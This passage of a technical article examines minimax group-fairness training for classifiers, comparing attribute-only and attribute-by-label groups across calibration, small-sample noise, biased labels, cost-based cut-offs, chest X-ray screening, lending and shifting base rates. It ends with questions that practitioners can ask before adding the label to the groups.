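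The accuracies allow a rough check of ordinary calibration. The minimax model was correct for about 74% of the patients who died and 76.2% of patients overall, and 11.4% of patients died. These figures imply that it gave about 29% of all patients a risk of death above 50%, but only about 29% of those patients died. If its probabilities were calibrated, more than half of them would have died. For the standard model, the corresponding share who died is about 60%, but it gave only about 4% of patients a risk above 50% and missed most of the deaths.

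When groups are defined by the attribute alone, the calibration error measures calibration in the usual sense, and minimax training seems to do it little harm. For logistic regression on the Adult data, the error was 0.026 for women and 0.013 for men after standard training, and 0.032 and 0.011 after minimax training. The changes are no larger than the variation between splits. On German Credit, the error fell for both sexes, but the dataset is too small to support a strong conclusion.

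### Limiting the exchange rate

The group weights also determine how many errors in one group count as much as one error in another. In the hospital data, white survivors over 55 outnumber non-white patients under 55 who died by about 140 to 1, so balanced training counts about 140 false alarms in the first group the same as one missed death in the second. The minimax weights can raise or lower this ratio.

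Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that such trade-offs may matter, and suggest limiting the ratio between the group weights. Applying the limit to each person's weight also limits the damage to calibration. If nobody's weight, relative to standard training, is more than 5 times anybody else's, the predicted odds can differ from the true odds by a factor of at most 5, so the classifier can predict at most 36% when the true probability is 10%. With such a limit, however, the worst-off group's risk may stay above the minimax value.

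### Small groups

Every two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups, and a two-valued label doubles it again. If the outcome is rare, splitting by label shrinks the smallest groups by more than half. In the hospital data, non-white patients under 55 make up 6.1% of the sample, and those in this group who died make up 0.4% of the sample.

An accuracy measured on $n$ cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true accuracy. For a true accuracy of 70%, this gives:

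| Cases in the group | Standard error | 95% range | Expected lowest result among eight such groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 points | 50% to 90% | 55% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 61% to 79% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 67% to 73% | 68% |

The last column assumes that all eight groups have the same true accuracy. With 20 cases each, one group will still typically have a measured accuracy of about 55%, and a developer could easily and wrongly conclude that the model performs worse on that group.

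Noise can also hide which group is worst off. Suppose the true accuracy is 75% in a group with 20 validation cases and 70% in a group with 1,000. The smaller group will look worse about 30% of the time. A minimax algorithm then moves weight to the smaller group and may make predictions worse for the larger one, which needed the help. APStar has this problem because it relies on validation risks. It also keeps the best round so far, which favours rounds that scored well by chance.

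In the skin-lesion results of Martinez and colleagues, the accuracies for the seven diagnoses after minimax training, averaged over five splits, range from 63.9% to 71.2%, a gap of 7.3 points. The average gap between the best and worst diagnosis within a split is larger, at 19.8 points. The researchers warn that computing gaps this way can make them look large, because the best and worst groups may change from split to split. Each test set has only about 22 dermatofibromas, and the accuracy on them varied by ±13.5 points.

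More data would solve the problem, but small groups require a lot of it. Measuring an accuracy of 70% to within five percentage points requires about 320 cases from the group. To include that many, a validation set needs about 81,000 patients if the group makes up 0.4% of patients, or about 5,300 if it makes up 6.1%.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* analyses linear models for two demographic groups and finds that estimation error from noisy training data can raise one group's risk while lowering the other's, even if it barely changes their weighted average. The trained model may then favour one group more than the developer intended when choosing the weights. This deviation shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size. When the groups differ a lot and the developer doesn't know how their features are distributed, it works best to divide a fixed amount of data roughly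 equally between them, even if one group has more weight.

Than argues more broadly that small groups are harder to learn even from perfect labels, and that clean data alone therefore cannot guarantee fairness. The argument about sample size is sound, but the theorem supporting it is weaker than it appears. It shows that, for any learning method, there is a case in which the ratio of everyone else's risk to the small group's risk averages at least 1/4. This bound does not rule out equal risks, which would give a ratio of 1.

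Sagawa and colleagues' allowance for group size, described earlier, addresses only part of the problem. They assume a model will do worse on a small group in testing than in training, which is usually true of networks that overfit. But validation noise can make the model's performance on a small group look better or worse than it is. Merging the smallest groups reduces this noise but can hide real differences between them.

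### When the recorded outcome is biased

The random label errors described earlier tend to make a rare group look worse than it is. Biased labels can have the opposite effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in B are sick, but doctors have diagnosed only 60 of them, mostly the obvious cases. The records list the other 40 as healthy. Now take a classifier that detects 80% of the diagnosed patients and 30% of the undiagnosed ones:

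| Patients in B | Number | Missed by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sick and diagnosed | 60 | 12 |
| Sick but recorded as healthy | 40 | 28 |
| All sick patients | 100 | 40 |

According to the records, the classifier misses 12 of the 60 sick patients in B, or 20%. When undiagnosed patients are included, it misses 40%. If the sick patients in A have a measured risk of 25%, minimax training will give them more weight, although the sick patients in B are worse off. The 12 undiagnosed patients whom the classifier detects count as false alarms, so training penalizes the model for detecting them.

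Putting more weight on "B, sick" would not necessarily help either. It would make the model better at finding patients who resemble the diagnosed ones, so it would help undiagnosed patients only if their features were similar.

Standard training uses the same records and learns the same bias. Minimax training on attribute-only groups does too, but it still assigns everyone to the right group. Attribute-by-label groups use the recorded outcome both to measure errors and to assign people to groups, so a wrong record also puts a person in the wrong group. Equalised odds has the same weakness because it also compares people with the same recorded outcome.

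Martinez and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that discrimination has not affected the training labels. This is reasonable for deaths in intensive care, which hospitals are unlikely to record wrongly. It is harder to defend for arrests as a measure of reoffending, since arrests also depend on where the police look. If the true labels can be established at some expense, a developer can check a sample. In the example above, testing 200 of the 940 patients in B who are recorded as healthy should reveal eight or nine who are sick.

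### Protecting groups that nobody has named

All these methods protect only the groups that the developer listed. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, tried to protect every group above a chosen minimum size, without knowing in advance who belongs to each one. The groups may depend on the features and the label in any way.

For any classifier, the worst-off group that makes up a share $\rho$ of the population consists of the people with the highest losses. The algorithm gives each training example $i$ a weight $\alpha_i$ of at most 1, with an average weight of $\rho$. It trains the model on the weighted losses, raises the weights of the examples with high losses, and repeats. Every weight stays slightly above zero, so the model also does as well as it can for everyone else.

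However, there is a limit to how small the protected groups can be. The 2020 manuscript of the paper proves that, for cross-entropy and the Brier score, the solution becomes useless once $\rho$ is at or below

$$\rho^* = |\mathcal{Y}|\; E_x\big[\min_y p(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible labels. The best classifier is then the uniform one, which gives every label the same probability for every person. With two labels, the expectation is the error rate of the best possible classifier, so $\rho^*$ is twice that error rate.

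The proof has three steps:

1. The uniform classifier has the same risk in every group, so the minimax value cannot be higher than that risk.
2. Suppose there is a group in which the labels are evenly split at every value of the features. No classifier can do better on that group than the uniform one.
3. Such a group exists whenever $\rho \le \rho^*$. With two labels, one can form it by taking everyone with the less common label at each value of the features, and an equal number of people with the more common one.

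The third step works only because group membership can depend on the label. Suppose 100 patients have identical notes and 10 of them die. A group made up of those 10 and 10 of the survivors has a death rate of 50%, and nothing in the notes distinguishes its members from the other 80 patients. If membership depended only on the features, the same membership rule would apply to all 100 patients, and the group's death rate at those notes would stay at 10%. Martinez and colleagues note that groups defined only by the features create no conflict. This is the earlier case, in which the label is independent of the group once the features are known.

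In the clinic example, minimax training produced a uniform classifier for B only when the test was uninformative. The blind version recreates that situation even when the features are informative, because it selects the survivors who look most like the dead. Fixed attribute-by-label groups prevent this because the group of survivors must also include the easy cases.

The formula agrees fairly well with the experiments. Standard models misclassify about 15% of people in the Adult data, which puts the critical size at about 30%. In the hospital data, predicting survival for everyone is wrong for 11.4% of patients, so the critical size is at most 23%. The manuscript gives these accuracies for the blind method:

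| Minimum group size | Adult, white people | Hospital, white patients |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 62.3% | 51.2% |
| 25% | 65.0% | 60.6% |
| 40% | 80.2% | 73.1% |

The researchers drew each predicted label at random according to the predicted probabilities, so a uniform classifier would score 50%. The hospital model scored close to 50% at a size of 15% and higher at 25%, as the formula predicts. The Adult model's predictions were still somewhat informative below its critical size, but much less so than at 40%. On records of reoffending, accuracy stayed between 53% and 56% in every ethnic group at all three sizes. Martinez and colleagues suggest that very noisy data may explain this.

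The method may also protect different people from those a fairness policy is meant to protect. With a minimum group size of 15% on the Adult data, the worst-off group consisted of people whose income was hard to predict. About 51% of them had high incomes, compared with 24% of the whole dataset, and 5.6% were Black, compared with 9.6% of the dataset.

Seven of the eight hospital groups are smaller than 15% of the sample. A blind method that covered groups of their size would have to use the uniform classifier, whereas minimax training on the eight named groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%. Blind methods therefore lose the most accuracy when their guarantee covers the small groups that motivate it. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) argues that the same critical size applies to its objective, which also protects unnamed groups.

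Martinez and colleagues suggest that policymakers who have no particular group size in mind decide how much overall performance they are willing to lose, then search for the smallest group size that stays within that limit. They also propose combining the blind method with a list of known groups, but leave this to future work.

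## When the choice of groups matters in practice

Adding the true label to the groups changes how minimax training weighs missed cases against false alarms, even if the developer meant only to protect a neglected group.

### Cut-offs and the cost of errors

Suppose a missed positive costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, a false alarm costs $C_{\text{fa}}$, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a person's calibrated probability of being positive is $p$, a negative prediction has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ and a positive one $(1-p)\,C_{\text{fa}}$. The general rule, as stated by Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to predict the class with the lowest expected cost. Here, that means predicting positive when $p$ is above

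$$t = \frac{C_{\text{fa}}}{C_{\text{fa}} + C_{\text{miss}}}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{fa}}} = \frac{1-t}{t}.$$

A cut-off of 50% counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, and a cut-off of 20% counts a missed case as four times as bad.

In group B of the clinic, where the readings of the sick and the healthy are equally spread out, the minimax cut-off equals the base rate of 10%. Minimax training therefore weights a missed case nine times as heavily as a false alarm, a ratio nobody chose on medical grounds. If the disease were rarer, with a base rate of 1%, the ratio would rise to 99 to 1, although missing a case would be no worse for the patient.

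Elkan also proved a theorem for building costs into training by changing the share of negative examples. For a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the developer keeps one negative example in nine. If 10% of the examples are positive, this leaves equal numbers of positives and negatives, so balancing the classes in that data is equivalent to choosing a cost ratio of 9 to 1.

The implied ratio can also differ between attribute groups. In the clinic's minimax solution with the lowest overall error, a missed case counts as much as 9 false alarms in B but only about 1.4 in A, where the cut-off corresponds to a probability of 41%. Relative to a false alarm, a missed case therefore counts more than six times as much in B as in A, though the disease may be equally harmful in both.

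### Stated costs compared with minimax training

The alternative is to train in the standard way, ask the people responsible how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed case, and set the cut-off accordingly. Suppose the clinic's answer is four. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients, half from each group, with each false alarm costing 1 and each missed case 4:

| Rule | Sick missed in A | Sick missed in B | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost |
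|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, cut-off of 50% | 28.2% | 76.3% | 80 | 33 | 355 |
| Standard, cut-off of 20% | 10.2% | 41.7% | 36 | 126 | 270 |
| Minimax | 22.7% | 22.7% | 45 | 139 | 320 |
| Cut-off of 20%, lowered in B to miss at most 30% | 10.2% | 30.0% | 30 | 155 | 277 |

Overall, the 20% cut-off produces fewer missed cases and false alarms than minimax training. It also weighs missed cases against false alarms in the same way for everyone, and the clinic can change that weighting without retraining the model. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, lean towards this approach. They note that standard or balanced training is likely to produce the model with the most accurate risk estimates. They also warn that enforcing equalised odds can move decisions away from the cut-offs in clinical guidelines, and minimax training on label-defined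 groups can do the same.

However, weighing errors the same way in both groups does not make their outcomes similar. With the 20% cut-off, the classifier still misses four times as large a share of the sick in B as in A. Minimax training is a way to require better protection for B's patients, even if the total weighted error rises. It is also useful when the people affected cannot agree on how to weigh the errors, or when the attribute is hidden and no single cut-off on the standard model can produce the required ranking.

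The last row of the table shows a compromise based on Diana and colleagues' relaxed method, with stated costs in place of overall error. Limiting the share of missed cases to 30% in every group raises the total cost by only about 2%, because small changes near the best cut-off add little to the total. If the clinic can use separate cut-offs, it can get much of the protection this way and still state its costs openly.

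### What makes the difference large or small

Take a single population in which the average readings of positives and negatives are $d$ standard deviations apart, with the same normal spread. The table shows the share of positives that standard training misses at different base rates, using a cut-off of 50%:

| Separation $d$ (AUC) | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Minimax, any base rate |
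|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.76) | 30.9% | 95.5% | nearly 100% | 30.9% |
| 2 (0.92) | 15.9% | 53.9% | 90.3% | 15.9% |
| 4 (0.998) | 2.3% | 7.3% | 19.7% | 2.3% |

With balanced labels, the two methods agree here no matter how weak the features are, though they could differ if one class were more spread out than the other. The gap grows as the base rate falls, and it grows faster when the features are weak. Even with an AUC of 0.998, the gap is 17 points when only 1% of cases are positive, so whether the classes are "nearly separable" depends on how rare the positives are.

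Unequal base rates create gaps between attribute groups too. With a separation of 2 in both groups, a model trained the standard way misses 28% of positives in a group with a 30% base rate and 54% in a group with a 10% base rate.

All these gaps depend on standard training treating false positives and false negatives as equally bad. If the developer lowers the cut-off to the base rate, the standard model in this example makes the same decisions as the minimax model. Some of the large gains in published comparisons, including the one on intensive-care notes, therefore come from replacing a 50% cut-off that few hospitals would choose for a rare and serious outcome.

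### Medical screening

In screening, a missed case can delay treatment, while a false alarm usually leads to another examination. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied missed cases in three public collections with over 700,000 X-rays in total. They trained networks to predict the label "no finding" (no sign of disease) and defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of ill patients who wrongly got that label. When computed for women, for example, this rate is the group risk of the attribute-by-label group "women with a disease".

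In the largest single collection, from Beth Israel Deaconess, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Rates were often higher still where these groups overlapped. For example, the model underdiagnosed Hispanic women more often than white women. In another collection, rates were highest among men and patients over 80, but the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80.

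The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis: the model wrongly flagged a smaller share of their healthy members as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective bias, since random noise would raise both rates. But they used one cut-off for everyone, chosen to maximise the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and a shared cut-off can produce the same pattern without any bias in the labels.

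Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, made this objection. In one of the collections, 9% of Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% of those under 40. Suppose X-rays separate ill from healthy patients equally well in both age groups ($d = 2$), and a calibrated model assigns "no finding" when its probability is above 30%. The results are then:

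| Age group | Share with no finding | Ill patients labelled healthy | Healthy patients labelled ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 9% | 4.2% | 39% |
| Under 40 | 21% | 10.8% | 22% |

The younger patients are underdiagnosed at a higher rate and overdiagnosed at a lower rate only because more of them are healthy. The higher underdiagnosis rate can still do harm, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when disease is less common in one group. But the cause affects the remedy. A different cut-off or different training weights can correct for unequal base rates, but if the labels systematically miss disease in one group, they have to be replaced. Bernhardt and colleagues add that biased test labels can make a fair model look unfair, because its correct diagnoses are counted as errors.

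Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist on the team read 1,200 reports that the automatic labelling program had marked "no finding". The radiologist agreed with the label only 64.1% of the time. Agreement did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for the oldest patients, for whom the models also performed worst. The models underdiagnosed Black patients more often than white patients and overdiagnosed them less often, with no significant difference in AUC. Zhang and colleagues point out that one cannot say which group such a model disadvantages without weighing the two errors. With groups defined by the attribute alone, no method, including Group DRO, did better for the worst-off group than balanced training.

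A much larger study by Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, supports the view that the cut-off matters more than the ranking. They tested 117 chest X-ray models, each detecting one of 13 findings, at two hospitals that record race. No model had a significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital, but false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding at one hospital and 6 at the other. Another 299 models showed the same pattern, including some whose image networks the researchers trained on racially balanced data.

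The tests could have missed modest differences in ranking. At the hospital with the larger gaps, an AUC difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, and the median observed difference was 0.06. Still, the results suggest checking each group's cut-off before retraining, as Lotfinia and colleagues recommend.

Lowering the cut-off for a rare disease can produce many false alerts, and it cannot make up for a model that barely recognises the disease. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) kept a model's scores fixed and lowered the cut-offs for rare findings, to detect as many as possible in the worst-off group while keeping precision on the validation data at 5% or more. That limit allows up to 19 false alerts for each correct one. On a test set of 1,500 images, the average share of rare findings missed fell from 47% to 27%, but alerts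 for them rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 images. The test set contained only 56 rare findings, so at least nine in ten alerts at the lower cut-offs were false. On a test set of nearly 79,000 images, the same change reduced the share missed from 87% to 74%, and Group DRO with the same kind of cut-off still missed 81%.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note three problems with using a separate cut-off for each group: small groups provide too little data to set cut-offs reliably, the number of cut-offs grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and race has unclear boundaries and people may report it inconsistently. Minimax training does not require assigning new patients to groups, but it still requires measuring the risks of the same small groups.

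### Lending

In lending, refusing someone who would have repaid mainly harms the applicant, while approving someone who defaults mainly costs the lender money, though it can also harm the borrower. Including both "women who repay" and "women who default" in a single list of groups treats these errors as comparable.

Suppose 10% of applicants would default, a repaid loan earns the lender \$1,000, and a default loses \$5,000. Lending is then profitable whenever the chance of default is below one in six. With a separation of $d = 2$ between the two kinds of applicant, the results per 1,000 applicants are:

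| Refuse if the chance of default exceeds | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters approved | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (standard training) | 16 | 54 | \$614,000 |
| 16.7% (lender's break-even point) | 88 | 24 | \$692,000 |
| 10% (minimax) | 143 | 16 | \$678,000 |

The worst-off group under standard training is the people who default, and the model's error on them is approving their loans. Minimax training reduces that error, but it also refuses many more people who would have repaid. Compared with the break-even rule, it refuses 55 more of these people per 1,000 applicants and earns the lender less.

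If the aim is to protect creditworthy applicants, the groups should include only people who repay, as in equality of opportunity. Minimising only the worst refusal rate among these groups would mean approving everyone, so the lender also needs to limit defaults, or else minimise its own costs while limiting refusals. A lender sees repayment only from people it approved, so it cannot tell from its records how many refused applicants would have repaid.

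### Unknown or shifting base rates

Statisticians first designed minimax classifiers for cases where the base rate is unknown. If a classifier's false negative and false positive rates are equal, its average error stays the same whatever the base rate. For group B, trained at a base rate of 10%, this gives the following average errors:

| Base rate in use | Standard, old cut-off | Standard, updated cut-off | Minimax |
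|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1% | 4.8% | 22.7% |
| 10% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 22.7% |
| 30% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 38.8% | 22.7% | 22.7% |

The standard classifier has a lower error than the minimax classifier as long as the base rate stays below about 28%. If the clinic can measure the new base rate and update the cut-off, the standard classifier does at least as well at every base rate. Minimax training is therefore most useful when the base rate could change a lot before anyone can measure it, as in an outbreak.

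Here, putting the label into the groups guards against changes in how many patients are sick. A classifier with a worst-group risk of 22.7% over the clinic's four groups has an average error of at most 22.7% in any mix of those groups. A guarantee for A and B alone covers only changes in the share of patients from each group. Neither guarantee covers a change in the disease that alters sick patients' test readings.

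Guarding against every possible mix is often excessive. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, use objectives that guard against a limited set of mixes. With group shares $\pi_g$ and average risk $\bar r$, one of the simplest is

$$\bar r + \kappa \sum_g \pi_g \max(0,\; r_g - \bar r), \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1.$$

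At $\kappa = 0$ this is standard training. A higher $\kappa$ gives more weight to groups with above-average risk, but never more than twice their standard weight. For the clinic's standard classifier, $\kappa = 1$ would multiply the weight of the sick in both groups by 1.8 and that of the healthy by 0.8. A missed case would then count 2.25 times as much as a false alarm, compared with 9 times for B under minimax training.

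### Minimax regret

One objection to minimax training is that it can focus on a group that is simply hard to predict. Minimax regret addresses this by subtracting the lowest risk $r_g^*$ that any classifier in the model class can achieve for the group:

$$\min_h \max_g \,\big[r_g(h) - r_g^*\big].$$

With attribute-only groups, this can change the solution. In the clinic with a visible attribute, standard training already gives A and B their lowest possible errors, 13.9% and 8.8%, so both have zero regret.

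With attribute-by-label groups, subtracting $r_g^*$ changes nothing. If the model class contains the two classifiers that give everyone the same label, the lowest possible risk is zero for every group, so regret equals risk. (With cross-entropy, a model may only get arbitrarily close to zero, but the result is the same.) The sick in B still have a regret of 76.3% under standard training. The subtraction was meant to allow for differences in difficulty, but $r_g^*$ doesn't reflect how hard the two labels are to tell apart, because the best classifier for each group ignores the other label.

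### Relative improvement

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (February 2026) criticises regret for comparing absolute amounts. Its main example predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone. Using age can reduce risk about ten times as much for the non-white workers as for the white workers. Minimax regret achieves 82% of the possible improvement for the non-white workers but leaves the white workers worse off than if the model had predicted the average income for everyone. Maximising the smallest relative improvement gives each group 57% of its possible improvement.

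For attribute-by-label groups, as noted earlier, the criterion amounts to minimising the largest ratio $r_g(h)/r_g^0$, where $r_g^0$ is the group's risk under the baseline. If the two largest ratios are equal at the solution, the baseline determines how many times higher one group's risk may be than another's. For the sick and healthy patients in B, with 0-1 loss, different baselines lead to these results:

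| Baseline | Baseline error: sick, healthy | Sick missed | False alarms among the healthy | Implied cost of a missed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag half of all patients at random | 50%, 50% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 9 false alarms |
| Flag 10% of patients at random | 90%, 10% | 52.7% | 5.9% | 2.6 false alarms |
| Standard classifier | 76.3%, 1.3% | 76.3% | 1.3% | 1 false alarm |
| Call everyone healthy | 100%, 0% | undefined | undefined | undefined |

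With a coin-flip baseline, the formula divides both groups' risks by the same number, so the solution is the ordinary minimax one. A baseline that flags 10% of patients at random is wrong on 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, so it allows the sick an error rate nine times that of the healthy. If the baseline is the standard classifier, the solution is also that classifier, because it is Pareto optimal and any change would make one of the two groups worse off. If the baseline calls everyone healthy, it makes no errors on the healthy, so the formula divides by zero.

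The paper recommends a simple baseline that ignores the features, and for classification it suggests predicting the overall base rate for everyone. At a base rate of 10%, the baseline cross-entropy is 2.30 for the sick and 0.105 for the healthy, so the criterion allows a loss 22 times as high among the sick. The paper advises against using a standard model as the baseline, since it already reflects a compromise between groups, and accepts that the result depends on the choice of baseline. This dependence may be acceptable when comparing attribute-only groups that differ in difficulty, but with attribute-by-label groups, choosing a baseline is another indirect way of choosing how heavily to weight each type of error.

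### Questions to answer before adding the label

A practitioner who is considering attribute-by-label groups should be able to answer the following questions:

- Who bears each kind of error, and roughly how much worse is one than the other? A range is enough to be useful. If a missed case is as bad as 5 to 20 false alarms, the cut-off should be between about 5% and 17%, and a minimax cut-off outside that range needs a separate justification.
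- Does the model rank cases about equally well in each attribute group? If it does, try moving the cut-off before retraining. If one group has a much lower AUC, look for better features or more data for that group.
- Will the attribute be available, and legal to use, when the model makes its predictions? If so, separate cut-offs are cheaper and easier to explain than minimax training. If not, retraining may be worth the extra cost.
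- Could the base rate change where the model is in use, and how soon would anyone notice? A hospital that learns its patients' outcomes within days can update a cut-off, whereas a lender may wait years to see who defaults.
- Does the recorded label mean the same thing in every group, and does the smallest group have enough cases to measure its risk? One of the rare findings in the study by Pham and colleagues had only three positive test images, too few to support any conclusion about that disease, let alone about subgroups of patients who have it.
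- What cost ratio do the final weights imply in each attribute group? It is the factor $w$ used earlier to correct the probabilities: how many times as much each positive in the group counts as each negative. Doctors or loan officers can judge a statement such as "one missed case counts as nine false alarms" much more easily than a list of group weights.
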